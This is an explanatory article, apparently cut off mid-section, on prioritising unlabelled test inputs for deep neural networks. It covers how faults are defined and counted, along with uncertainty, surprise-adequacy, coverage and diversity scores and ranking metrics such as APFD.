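# Test-input prioritisation in deep learning: finding faults and improving the model

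## Testing a neural network when labels are costly

Test-input prioritisation is a technique for testing deep neural networks when it is expensive to have people label inputs with the correct answers. A team has a trained network and a large collection of unlabelled inputs, but can afford to label only a small part of it. A prioritisation method ranks the inputs so that those the network probably gets wrong come first, and people label them in that order. Software engineers have ordered conventional tests in a similar way for decades. Researchers began applying the idea to neural networks around 2017, and many of them assumed that the inputs that expose errors are also the best ones to train on next.

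### How a classifier works and learns

Most of this research concerns classifiers, which take an input, such as a photograph, and return one label from a fixed list. A neural network does this in layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The last layer produces one score per label.

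Scores can be any size, including negative, so the network converts them into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

p_j = exp(o_j) / (exp(o_1) + exp(o_2) + … + exp(o_q))

Here o_j is the score for class j and q is the number of classes. Suppose a network that recognises road signs gives one photograph the scores 1.0 for "50 km/h", 2.2 for "80 km/h" and 0.3 for "no overtaking". (The scores come from the textbook chapter *Softmax Regression*, where the classes are cat, chicken and dog.) The exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which sum to about 13.09, so the output probabilities are 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability, here "80 km/h". Many methods for choosing test inputs use only these three probabilities, although an output of 0.69 does not guarantee that answers with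 that probability are right 69% of the time.

Training needs photographs whose correct labels are known. The loss measures how badly the network did on one photograph, and for classifiers it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If the network gives a road sign probability 0.69 of being an 80 and 0.10 of being a no-overtaking sign, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37, if the sign is an 80, and −log 0.10, or about 2.30, if it is a no-overtaking sign. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss over the training set small. For each batch of images, the training program computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

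The gradient with respect to each class's score is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is correct. When the correct answer is 80, the gradient is (0.21, −0.31, 0.10), so a step raises the score for 80 and lowers the other two. If a step changed the scores by exactly those amounts, the probability of "80 km/h" would rise from 0.69 to 0.78. In practice, a step changes the weights, which changes the scores indirectly.

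Gradient methods can't train a classifier directly on accuracy, the share of inputs it gets right. A tiny change in the weights almost never flips an answer from wrong to right, so the error count stays flat and its derivative is zero. Training therefore lowers a loss, while testers mostly count errors. The loss and the error count usually move together, but they are different quantities.

### The pool and the labelling budget

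Suppose a team has a road-sign classifier that is 95% accurate. The team's test cars collect 10,000 new, unlabelled photographs of signs. The team can choose which photographs to label from this set, called the pool. It has money for 200 labels, its labelling budget.

If the new photographs resemble the old ones, the classifier gets about 500 of them wrong, but nobody knows which. Labelling 200 at random would find around ten mispredictions. With a perfect ranking, all 200 labelled photographs would be mispredictions, and about 300 more would remain undiscovered. Real methods find somewhere between ten and 200.

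The example is invented, but it resembles a real benchmark. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) presents 51,840 images of German road signs in 43 classes, taken from about ten hours of video. The systems it compares scored between 92.34% and 99.46%, and people averaged 98.84%. The best entry on the Institut für Neuroinformatik's leaderboard for the benchmark is 99.71%, so the example's 95%, a round figure for the arithmetic, is well below what the best systems reach. The errors were unevenly distributed. Most systems confused speed limits with other speed limits and triangular danger signs with other danger signs. One overexposed right-of-way sign, photographed repeatedly as the car passed, accounted for more than 15% of the best system's errors, which suggests that many mispredictions can share one fault, or underlying cause.

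Labels for cropped photographs of road signs may not be very expensive. At ten seconds each, one person could label the whole pool in under 28 hours, and a team with a modest budget might choose to do so. Stallkamp and colleagues did find that having someone classify all 12,630 of their test images was "very tedious", and they asked only one person to do it. The work also grows with the number of classes. In *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification*, Ertler, Mislej and colleagues (2019) covered 313 kinds of sign from around the world using 15 trained annotators, with at least two of them looking at each sign. No annotator could remember the whole catalogue, so the group trained a second neural network to sort the template pictures by similarity, with the probable match at the top.

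Other kinds of label need far more time or expertise. *KITTI-360* (2021), a dataset of street scenes, cites 1.5 hours per image for outlines accurate to the pixel, against 7 minutes for coarse ones. Its own annotators needed only 0.75 minutes per image because they labelled in 3D, where one annotation covers many frames. At 1.5 hours an image, the pool of 10,000 would take 15,000 hours to label and the 200 chosen images would take 300. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points to medical diagnosis and protein structure, where the labeller must be a specialist, and notes that several annotators commonly check each label. A deployed system may also collect new data every day, faster than anyone can label it.

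Running the network costs little by comparison. The team can put all 10,000 photographs through the classifier and record every output probability before paying for a single label, which makes ranking possible. In *DeepGini*, an early and influential method of this kind, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019) argued that the computing time is negligible compared with the cost of labelling. They also argued that ranking is practical because, if the money runs out halfway, the labels already bought are the most useful ones.

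Li and colleagues separate prioritisation, which orders the entire pool, from selection, which picks a subset. The difference matters mainly when the team has not decided how much to spend, since with a fixed budget of 200 labels, the first 200 inputs in any ranking are a selection. In *AdaStop*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a rule for setting the budget. Labelling an input costs c, finding a fault is worth v, and the team stops once the estimated rate of new faults per label drops below c/v. If finding a fault is worth ten times the cost of a label, labelling pays only while at least one image in ten is misclassified. Random choice from the road-sign pool, where the rate is one in twenty, would never pay. Across several datasets, networks and ranking methods, their rule found 65–84% of the faults with 9–31% of the labelling budget.

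### Three aims for the same 200 labels

The team could want three different things from its labels, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) define these goals formally in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*. Here M is the model, P is the pool, S is the chosen set of 200 and acc(M, S) is the model's accuracy on that set.

If the team wants to expose mispredictions, it should choose S to make acc(M, S) as low as possible. A set on which the classifier gets 120 of 200 images wrong is a great success by this standard. Safety engineers have this aim when they want to see how a system fails before it goes on the road.

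It may instead want to know how accurate the classifier is on the new photographs. The best S is then the one that minimises the gap between acc(M, S) and acc(M, P). A set with ten errors in 200 would be ideal because its accuracy equals the true 95%. Random choice does this fairly well, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points at this size. The set with 120 errors would give an estimate of only 40%.

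The remaining aim is to supply data for retraining. Retraining starts from the network's existing weights and runs for a few more passes, usually on the old training data together with the newly labelled images. The retrained network is M′. The team wants the S that makes M′ as accurate as possible on the photographs in the pool outside S. It must leave S out of that test because a network can get an image right simply by having trained on it. The German benchmark has 39,210 training images, so 200 new ones would be about half a percent of the combined training set.

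In *Test Optimization in DNN Testing*, a survey of 90 papers, Hu, Guo and colleagues add another use, choosing the best of several candidate models, which has its own small literature. They also found that the 46 papers on finding wrongly predicted inputs used 14 different names for the task, including "error detection", "test selection" and "fault revealing". Such loose naming makes it easy to confuse one aim with another, and the evaluations have not made the differences clearer. Of the 15 selection criteria that Zhang and colleagues compared, earlier work had studied nine for a single aim, five for two and none for all three.

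### Patching a program and retraining a network

In ordinary software, finding errors and improving the system seem like one activity. If a test shows that a parking-fee program charges the wrong amount on 29 February, a developer finds the faulty line, corrects it and runs the test again. The program is better because the test revealed the bug, so nobody needs a separate study to show that such tests are useful.

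Suppose the road-sign team finds a snow-covered 80 sign that its classifier reads as a 30. No line of code contains the mistake, because training produced the classifier's weights from data. The team would usually label the photograph, add it to the training set and retrain. This changes weights that the classifier also uses for other photographs. Even a single-layer softmax classifier that sorts 28 × 28 pixel pictures of clothes into ten classes has 7,840 weights, and each one links a pixel to a class score for every picture. Retraining may fix the snowy sign and many like it, fix only that photograph, or fix it and cause errors on others.

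*RobOT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proposes generating test cases specifically for retraining. It argues that the usefulness of a bug-revealing test "requires no justification" in traditional software, but that a test case for a neural network can only be judged useful after taking retraining into account, a step it says the testing literature had largely overlooked. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) examined neuron coverage, a family of measures of how many of a network's neurons a set of tests activates, modelled on the way programmers measure how much code their tests run. It noted that retraining often raised accuracy somewhat, but that it was unclear whether tests with higher coverage brought more improvement. Dong, Liu and colleagues trained 25 networks, retrained each one on three kinds of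 adversarial example (inputs altered slightly so that the network gets them wrong) and compared the resulting 100 models. Higher coverage was not associated with better resistance to such inputs.

Patches to ordinary programs can also introduce new errors. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, by Yin, Yuan and colleagues, studied such incorrect fixes in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. The guarantee given by Wang and colleagues holds only if these regressions are infrequent. Nor is retraining the only way to change a network. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025), which describes repairing a classifier trained on a company's car images, notes that retraining needs data and does not always correct the defect the developers had in mind. It instead changes a small number of weights directly, chosen to preserve the answers that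 are already correct. *RepTran* (2026) does something similar for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It treats the two approaches as complementary, with full retraining for overall improvement when time and data allow, and direct repair for controlled changes when they do not. Direct repair is much closer to a patch, but retraining remains the usual fix, and most work on choosing test inputs assumes it.

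Showing that retraining on the errors found in testing improves the model requires separate evidence. The usual argument for skipping that evidence is that a network is likely to be wrong on inputs where it is uncertain, and that training on those errors should teach it the most because they show what it has not learned. If this is right, the road-sign team can use the same 200 labels both to find bugs and to retrain the network. If the inputs that expose the most errors are not the ones that improve the model most, the team has to decide which goal to use its labels for.

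## What counts as a fault in a neural network

Researchers who test neural networks use the word "fault" to mean a single misprediction, a group of similar mispredictions, or a mistake in how the network was trained. Suppose the road-sign team could see all 500 of its classifier's mispredictions. Under the first meaning, there are 500 faults. Under the second, there are 40 if the photographs sort into 40 groups, such as snow-covered signs and signs half hidden by a branch. Under the third, there is one if a programmer set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, ten times too high.

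### Mispredictions, shared causes and mistakes in training

Software engineers distinguish a failure, the wrong behaviour someone observes, from a fault, the defect behind it. When the parking-fee program overcharges on 29 February, the overcharge is the failure and the bad line of code is the fault. In *TopoMap*, De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella (2025) apply the same distinction to neural networks, where an incorrect prediction is a failure and the fault is the underlying defect in the model. But nobody can locate that defect as they would a bad line of code, so many researchers, including Feng and colleagues in their tests of DeepGini, count mispredictions instead.

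Papers disagree about whether a misprediction shows that a network has a fault. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, write that it does. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) argues that a wrong answer need not mean there is a bug, because no network can guarantee complete accuracy. The second view seems closer to practice. Someone can write a parking-fee program that always charges correctly, but even people misread some of the German road signs, so a classifier that matched them would still make mistakes. *Arachne* (2019), which proposes a way to repair networks, leaves open whether a misbehaving network contains a fault and uses the word "fault" only "for the sake of convenience".

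Errors are easier to recognise as a defect when they share a cause. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network that should tell castles from palaces but relies on whether the sky is cloudy. A biased set of training photographs can easily cause this, and the network may then get hundreds of photographs wrong for the same reason.

The remaining sense of "fault" is a mistake in the training program or its settings. De Vita and colleagues quote such a definition from earlier work by Humbatova, in which a fault is a component's inability to do its task because of a human mistake in development or training. In *Deep4ge*, Jahan (2026) built a large collection of these faults from 59 training programs that developers had posted on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. She repaired the programs, then deliberately broke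 them with 27 kinds of code change, including a bad learning rate, the wrong loss function and a missing activation function. This produced 14,227 training runs, 9,845 of them faulty.

Jahan counted a code change as a fault only if it measurably changed the model's accuracy. She trained the original and the altered program 15 times each, and discarded the altered program as probably equivalent to the original unless the difference in accuracy was statistically significant, with an effect size of at least half a standard deviation. A fault in this sense is a property of the training procedure, so no single photograph can reveal it. Such faults are also hard to detect from training logs. A standard classifier given summaries of the full logs separated faulty runs from correct ones with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed faults and false alarms) of 0.825, while labelling every run faulty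 scored 0.818. Other measures showed a modest gain over guessing. Jahan warns that deliberately inserted faults may not resemble those that occur naturally.

The three counts can differ. One bad learning rate may produce dozens of groups of mispredictions, and a group may exist even though nobody made a recognisable mistake. If the road-sign team trained only on summer photographs, its errors on snowy signs have a shared cause, but whether leaving out winter was a mistake depends on where the cars were meant to drive. For test-input prioritisation, the shared cause is the most useful meaning of "fault", because a tester can find shared causes by labelling photographs.

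### Counting faults by clustering mispredictions

Counting shared causes requires deciding which mispredictions belong together. Aghababaeyan and colleagues automated this with a five-step method that other researchers have since adopted.

1. Run the trained network on both the training set and the test set, and collect every input it gets wrong. For one small network that reads handwritten digits, this gave 8,055 training images and 1,215 test images.
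2. Describe each image by 512 numbers taken from VGG-16, a separate network trained on millions of everyday photographs. These numbers reflect properties such as shape and colour. Rescale each one to run from 0 to 1.
3. Add two more numbers, the correct class and the class that the tested network chose. An 80 sign read as a 30 then differs from an 80 sign read as a 50, even if the photographs look alike.
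4. Compress the 514 numbers to a few with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep neighbouring points close together. Points in a space with hundreds of dimensions are so spread out that groups are hard to separate.
5. Run HDBSCAN, an algorithm that treats dense regions of points as clusters and the sparse points between them as noise. Count each cluster as one fault.

Both algorithms have settings that change the result, such as the smallest group that counts as a cluster. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried several combinations and kept the one that scored best on two standard measures of how compact and well separated the clusters are. They also inspected heatmaps of the clusters' features. Across six network-dataset pairs, the method found between 85 and 187 faults.

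These counts depend on the clustering as well as the network. The digit reader had 9,270 mispredictions and 85 faults, or about 109 mispredictions per fault. A network trained on Cifar-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had 2,880 mispredictions and 187 faults, or about 15 per fault. The second network may really have about twice as many things wrong with it, but changing the minimum cluster size could also change either count.

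The noise points are a more serious problem. Aghababaeyan and colleagues deleted them because an input outside every cluster has no fault under their definition. This removed between 3% and 9% of each network's test mispredictions. Deleting them makes sense for estimating a minimum number of faults. In safety testing, though, a strange one-off failure may be what engineers most need to see, and labelling it would not count as finding a fault.

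The method also needs the correct class of every misprediction, so a team can't use it to choose which inputs to label. Researchers use it to evaluate a selection method by hiding a dataset's known labels from that method, then counting the clusters its chosen inputs fall into.

### The fault detection rate

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DeepGD*, turned the cluster count into a score for comparing selection methods, called the fault detection rate:

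FDR(S) = |F_S| / min(|S|, |F|)

Here S is the chosen set of |S| inputs, |F_S| is the number of faults it reveals and |F| is the number that the whole dataset reveals. A set reveals a fault if it contains at least one misprediction from that fault's cluster. The denominator is the most faults that S could reveal, since a set can't reveal more faults than it has inputs, or more than the whole dataset reveals.

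The paper gives an example of a dataset with four faults. A set of ten inputs with four mispredictions, each from a different cluster, has a rate of 4 / min(10, 4), or 100%. A set of three inputs with two mispredictions from the same cluster has a rate of 1 / min(3, 4), or 33%.

The network mispredicts only 40% of the inputs in the ten-input set. Aghababaeyan and colleagues compare this set with another of the same size, in which the network mispredicts 70% of the inputs but many of the mispredictions are near copies of one another. The second set has more mispredictions, but they argue that the first is more informative because it may reveal more distinct problems, and that repeatedly exposing the same problem wastes the labelling budget. If all seven mispredictions in the second set came from a single cluster, its fault detection rate would be 25%.

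Real methods can differ just as sharply in how many mispredictions and clusters they find. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a network classified film reviews as positive or negative. A surprise-adequacy criterion, which prefers inputs whose internal activations are unlike those from training, found an average of 123 mispredictions from only 2 clusters, while a hybrid criterion found 34.5 from 7.5 clusters. Some of the study's cluster counts can't be right, though. Every cluster must contain at least one misprediction, but in a test on Android apps, random choice found an average of 0.25 mispredictions and 4.25 clusters.

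The rate gives every cluster equal weight. If 200 of the road-sign errors come from glare and five from a rare sign for low-flying aircraft, one photograph from either group adds the same amount to the rate. A team that wants to reduce accidents would probably care which problem is more common, and seven similar errors in a sample of ten are at least weak evidence that a problem is widespread.

One photograph is also rarely enough to work out a cause. An engineer who sees a single misread sign can't tell whether the snow, the angle or the faded paint was responsible. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, cite their own user study, in which five random images per cluster were enough for an analyst to identify the cause correctly. So some of the repeated failures that add nothing to the fault detection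 rate would help engineers diagnose the cause.

### Whether a cluster is a cause

Similar-looking errors may have different causes, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested their clusters by retraining. They took the ten largest clusters for each of two Cifar-10 networks. For each cluster, they retrained the network on the original training data plus 85% of the cluster's mispredictions, and tested it on the remaining 15% and on all the other clusters. They repeated this five times with different random splits. The original network misclassified all these images, so any accuracy above zero is an improvement.

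Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on four kinds of data, with three randomly chosen clusters for each.

| Test | Data | Accuracy on the rest of the same cluster | Accuracy on other clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghababaeyan and colleagues | Cifar-10, 12-layer network | 67% | 28% |
| Aghababaeyan and colleagues | Cifar-10, ResNet20 | 69% | 30% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Handwritten digits | 67% | 21% |
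| Zhang and colleagues | Steering angles | 87% | 19% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Android apps | 81% | 32% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Film reviews | 79% | 16% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that each cluster represents a distinct fault. The gap between the columns is large and appears in every row, which shows that the clusters capture something about how the network responds to training, but not that each one is a distinct fault.

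The sample was small, with three clusters and one network for each kind of data, and the results varied. Retraining on one cluster of Android apps fixed 85% of its own held-out errors and 42% of the errors in other clusters, and 42% is a lot if the faults are really distinct. For one cluster of film reviews, the figures were 56% and 23%.

The test also can't distinguish a common cause from similarity. Training on a photograph changes the network's output most for photographs that resemble it, whatever caused the mistakes. Suppose the classifier misreads two blue-tinted 80 signs, one because of the tint and the other because of a scratch. If the photographs look alike, labelling the first and retraining may well correct the second.

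Aghababaeyan and colleagues use the correct class as one of the features for clustering, so most images in a cluster will have the same label. A network retrained on 50 misread 80 signs from a cluster can improve on the rest by answering "80" more readily for that sort of picture, which would not help with a cluster of no-overtaking signs. A stricter test would retrain on a random group of misread 80 signs from several clusters. If that worked as well as retraining on one cluster, the clusters would add little beyond the labels.

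The castle example shows how the method can also count one fault as two. If most castles in the training photographs stood under cloudy skies, the network would call a castle under a clear sky a palace, and a palace under a cloudy sky a castle. The two groups of photographs look different and have opposite labels, so the method would probably count them as separate faults.

A more convincing test begins with failures whose causes are already known. Attaoui and colleagues did this with six systems, including ones that detect drowsy drivers and unattended children in cars. They created failures through realistic conditions, such as poor lighting or a badly configured camera, and compared 99 clustering pipelines. With the best ones, 94.3% of the images in an average cluster had the same cause, and the clusters captured 96.7% of the causes. This held even when a cause accounted for less than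 a tenth of the failures. However, all the causes changed how the images looked, which is the easiest kind for a method based on image features. Engineers also have to inspect each cluster to name its cause. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (2022), which describes one of the earlier pipelines, says only that similarities within a cluster "may suggest" the cause.

De Vita and colleagues instead linked clusters to mistakes in training. They clustered inputs by their features, without using the network, and checked which clusters exposed deliberately inserted defects. Often one or a few clusters were enough. Choosing inputs this way exposed the defects with 100% probability using 9% of the inputs, compared with 65% for the same number of random inputs. This is good evidence that the harm from a training mistake can be concentrated in particular regions of the input space, at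 least for inserted mistakes.

### Cases that are hard to count

All of these counts start from a list of mispredictions, and it isn't always clear what belongs on the list.

The simplest problem is a wrong label. If the network reads an 80 sign correctly but the labeller typed 30, the comparison shows a misprediction although the network was right. In a random sample of 200 road signs with ten real mispredictions, a 2% labelling error rate would make about four of the 190 correct predictions look wrong, so more than a quarter of the apparent mispredictions would be false. In a sample of the same size with 120 real mispredictions, the same rate would add fewer than two. Aghababaeyan and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that every label in their datasets is correct, but a team buying its own labels can't assume that. A labelling mistake in the training set is different because it may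 cause the network to make real errors later.

If half of people would read a handwritten digit as a 4 and half as a 9, the network's "9" is a misprediction only because the person who labelled the image chose 4. Enough such digits would form a dense cluster, which the clustering method would report as a fault. More training wouldn't remove it, since the handwriting itself is ambiguous. A sensible rule would be to count an error only when no careful reader would accept the network's answer, but this needs several labels per image.

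Whether a misprediction on a synthetic image counts as a fault depends on which inputs the network is supposed to handle. Aghababaeyan and colleagues describe adversarial examples as mostly unrealistic and use natural images instead. Zhang and colleagues use both. Their best digit reader mispredicted 132 of 10,000 ordinary test images (98.68% accuracy). When they replaced half the test set with adversarial images, it mispredicted 4,994 (50.06% accuracy). The same network therefore has 132 errors or nearly 5,000, depending on whether it is expected to face an attacker. A synthetic image so distorted that people can't tell what it shows has no correct label, so it shouldn't count at all.

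Faults are harder to define for steering angles because they are numbers, not classes. A network that predicts 4.1 degrees when the driver turned the wheel by 4.0 has not made a meaningful error. Zhang and colleagues count an error when the difference exceeds a threshold, and average the number of errors over 11 thresholds from 0 to 25 degrees. At a threshold of 0, nearly every prediction counts as wrong. The test sets averaged 125 inputs, so this threshold adds about 11 to the average count, however good the network is. For one of the networks, random selection found an average of 41.75 mispredictions, more than a quarter of which come from the threshold of 0.

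Averaging avoids an arbitrary threshold, but it would be better to choose a threshold based on how errors affect the car's driving. An error of five degrees may be harmless in a car park and dangerous on a motorway, and a bad prediction for one video frame may not matter if the next one corrects it. Attaoui and colleagues distinguish testing a network alone from testing the whole system, for example in a driving simulator, and only the second kind of test can show whether the car leaves its lane.

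### Using concepts to find faults

Clustering leaves engineers with a pile of pictures and no description of what they have in common. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, use words to help find failures in the first place. Their method relies on CLIP, a model from OpenAI that can measure how well a phrase matches a picture. For each image, it finds the ten closest concepts from a long list, and then computes a concept failure ratio for each concept:

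CFR(concept) = misclassified training images with the concept / all training images with the concept

Suppose "snow" is among the concepts for 400 of the road-sign team's training photographs, and the classifier gets 60 of them wrong, so the ratio for snow is 0.15. If the ratio for "sky" is 0.02, a new photograph with snow in it is a better candidate for labelling than one with only sky.

Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, estimates how likely the network is to get an image wrong. Its inputs are the ratios of the image's ten concepts, the network's output scores, which measure its uncertainty, and how strongly the nearest training images support the network's answer. To save time, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues use a linear mapping to translate the tested network's internal representation of each new image into CLIP's, instead of running CLIP itself. Ranking 50,000 test images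 from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, took about 14 minutes.

The paper compares CAFD with five other methods on three image datasets, using the clustering method of Aghababaeyan and colleagues to count faults. With labels for 1% of the test images, CAFD's fault detection rates were 0.75, 0.78 and 0.81, compared with 0.68, 0.68 and 0.76 for the best competitor. These gains are 7, 10 and 5 percentage points, but the paper reports them as 22%, 31% and 21% because it divides each one by the gap between the competitor's rate and a perfect score. CAFD had the highest rate at every budget tested.

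It is also risky to compare fault detection rates across budgets. On Cifar-10, where the clustering gave 319 faults, CAFD's rate fell from 0.75 with 100 labels to 0.57 with 300, then rose to 0.73 with 500. CAFD found more faults each time (about 75, 171 and 233), but the rate's denominator grew from 100 to 300 and then stopped at 319, the total number of faults.

A high concept failure ratio is only a correlation. Snow may appear in failed photographs because dim winter light, rather than the snow, causes the errors. The ratios also come from the training set, and a network that has learned its training images almost perfectly makes few errors there to count. The logistic regression learns to predict whether the network will get an image wrong, not which cluster the error will fall into. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues acknowledge that the fault totals, which reach 5,801 for ImageNet, are approximate.

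## How methods pick inputs that are likely to be mispredicted

A team has to rank inputs before they are labelled, so it needs a score that doesn't depend on the labels and tends to be high when the network is wrong. CAFD learns such a score from the network's past mistakes. Most other methods use a fixed formula, and the simplest formulas need only the network's output probabilities.

### Scores from the output probabilities

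Suppose the road-sign classifier has only three classes. It gives one photograph the probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and another 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The second answer looks less safe, and an uncertainty score expresses this as a number. DeepGini, the score that Feng and colleagues proposed, is

DeepGini(x) = 1 − (p_1² + p_2² + … + p_q²)

The first photograph scores 1 − (0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.0025) = 0.185 and the second scores 1 − (0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01) = 0.58, so the second ranks higher. The score is zero when the network puts all the probability on one class, and highest when every class has the same probability. It equals the chance that two labels drawn independently from the network's predicted probabilities would differ, which is 58% for the second photograph.

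Three other scores use the same probabilities. In the table, p_max is the highest probability, p_second is the next highest and the logarithm is natural.

| Score | Formula | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 1 − sum of p² | 0.185 | 0.58 |
| Maximum probability | 1 − p_max | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Margin | 1 − (p_max − p_second) | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Entropy | −sum of p log p | 0.39 | 0.94 |

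With three or more classes, the scores can rank inputs differently. For example, one photograph might have the probabilities 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02, and another 0.45, 0.28 and 0.27. The margin ranks the first photograph higher because its top two classes are almost tied. The other three scores rank the second higher because its probability is more spread out.

With two classes, the four scores in the table always rank inputs the same way. If the larger probability is p, the other is 1 − p, and the scores become 2p(1 − p), 1 − p, 2(1 − p) and −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). Each of these falls as p rises from 0.5 to 1, so each one sorts the inputs by p, lowest first.

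Maximum probability has the simplest justification. If the output probabilities were accurate, the chance that the network's answer is wrong would be 1 − p_max, or 0.5 for the second photograph. DeepGini's 0.58 would be the error rate of a classifier that picked its answer at random in proportion to its probabilities, which an ordinary classifier doesn't do. Real output probabilities are often too high, but the ranking can still be correct. If a network is right 90% of the time when its top probability is 0.99, and 70% of the time when it is 0.90, the order is still correct. The ranking gets worse when the network is overconfident about some inputs and not about others.

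### Scores from the activations

Other methods look inside the network at the activations, the numbers that its neurons output for a given input. Surprise adequacy compares the activations for a new input with those from the training set, usually in one layer. Write a(x) for the list of activations that input x produces there. The likelihood-based version, LSA, is

LSA(x) = −log f(a(x))

where f estimates how densely the training activations fill the space around a(x). The estimate places a small bell-shaped bump on each training input's activations and adds up the bumps. An input in an empty region has a low density and therefore a high LSA.

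The distance-based version, DSA, works only for classifiers:

DSA(x) = distance from a(x) to a(t) / distance from a(t) to a(u)

Here t is the nearest training input to x in the class the network chose for x, and u is the nearest training input to t from any other class. For example, a photograph classified as an 80 sign might lie 2 units from the nearest training photograph of an 80 sign, which in turn lies 8 units from the nearest training photograph of a different sign. The DSA is then 2/8 = 0.25. If the distances were 6 and 3, the DSA would be 2, and the classification would have much weaker support.

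The basic form of neuron coverage, which is modelled on code coverage, counts the neurons that a set of inputs S activates above some threshold:

NC(S) = neurons above the threshold for at least one input in S / all neurons

K-multisection neuron coverage, or KMNC, is finer. It takes the range of activations that each neuron showed during training and cuts it into k equal sections:

KMNC(S) = sections that at least one input in S reaches / (k × number of neurons)

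If a neuron's activation ranged from 0 to 10 in training and that range is split into k = 5 equal sections, an activation of 7 falls in the section from 6 to 8, while an activation of 12 falls outside every section.

Both formulas score a set of inputs, so ranking individual inputs needs another rule. The total method sorts inputs by how much each one covers alone. The additional method starts with the input that covers the most, then keeps adding the input that covers the most neurons or sections still uncovered. This method gives a more varied list but takes far longer.

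A test can't reveal a bug in a line of code it never runs, so running more lines gives it more chances to find one. This reasoning doesn't carry over well to neural networks, because nearly every input passes through nearly every neuron, and no single neuron contains the fault behind errors on snowy signs. *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (2019) made this argument early, citing how computation is spread across the whole network, and proposed uncertainty scores instead. Aghababaeyan and colleagues also note that a few inputs are enough to reach the maximum of some coverage criteria, which then can't be used to distinguish the remaining inputs.

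### Diversity of the chosen set

If the team's test car passes one badly lit sign and takes thirty photographs of it, an uncertainty score may put all thirty at the top of the list. A diversity criterion guards against this. Geometric diversity, which Aghababaeyan and colleagues use in DeepGD, describes each image by a row of numbers from VGG-16, puts the rows for a set S into a matrix F, and computes

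GD(S) = det(F × Fᵀ)

The determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For two images, this shape is a parallelogram. If both rows have length 1, its squared area is 1 when the rows are perpendicular and about 0.03 when they are only 10 degrees apart, as they might be for two frames of the same sign.

Geometric diversity doesn't use the network's outputs or activations, so it can't identify images the network is likely to misclassify. DeepGD therefore searches for sets with both a high average DeepGini score and high geometric diversity. It starts with random sets of the required size and improves them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the better candidates. Across five networks and four image datasets, it was up to 4 percentage points better at revealing faults than the second-best method, with faults counted by cluster.

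Geometric diversity can't compare sets of images when the budget is larger than the number of features. The rows can't all be linearly independent, so the determinant is always zero. With 512 features, the number in the clustering method described earlier, every set of 600 images scores zero.

### Measuring how good a ranking is

Most studies compare rankings by the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD, a measure from conventional software testing. For this measure, each misprediction counts as a fault:

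APFD = 1 − (TF_1 + TF_2 + … + TF_m) / (n × m) + 1 / (2n)

Here n is the number of inputs, m is the number of mispredictions and TF_i is the position of the i-th misprediction in the list. Suppose a method ranks ten photographs and the mispredictions are at positions 1, 2 and 5. The positions add up to 8, so the APFD is 1 − 8/30 + 1/20, or 0.783. If the mispredictions were at positions 1, 2 and 3, the APFD would be 0.85.

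A random order gives an APFD of 0.5 on average, however many mispredictions there are, because the average position of the mispredicted inputs is then (n + 1)/2. A perfect ranking has an APFD of 1 − e/2, where e is the error rate on the test set, so the best possible score is 0.995 for a network that gets 1% of inputs wrong and 0.85 for one that gets 30% wrong. An APFD of 0.80 could therefore be mediocre for the first network but close to the best possible for the second.

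APFD also covers the entire list, while a team that can label only 200 inputs cares about the first 200. Computing APFD for only the labelled part can give a higher score to a set with fewer mispredictions, as Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2025) point out in *MetaSel*. If one method's first ten choices have mispredictions at positions 1 and 2, its APFD for those ten is 0.90. If the first eight of another method's ten choices are mispredictions, its APFD is only 0.60, although it found four times as many.

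For fixed budgets, researchers use test relative coverage (TRC), which is calculated like the fault detection rate in the previous section but counts mispredictions instead of clusters. If the road-sign team labels 200 inputs and finds 120 of the 500 mispredictions, its TRC is 120/200, or 0.6.

### Simple scores against elaborate ones

Feng and colleagues reported that DeepGini beat coverage methods, but they trained few networks and did not compare it with simpler uncertainty scores. Weiss and Tonella (2022) repeated the work on a much larger scale in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, comparing 39 methods: DeepGini, four other uncertainty methods, ten surprise methods and 24 coverage methods.

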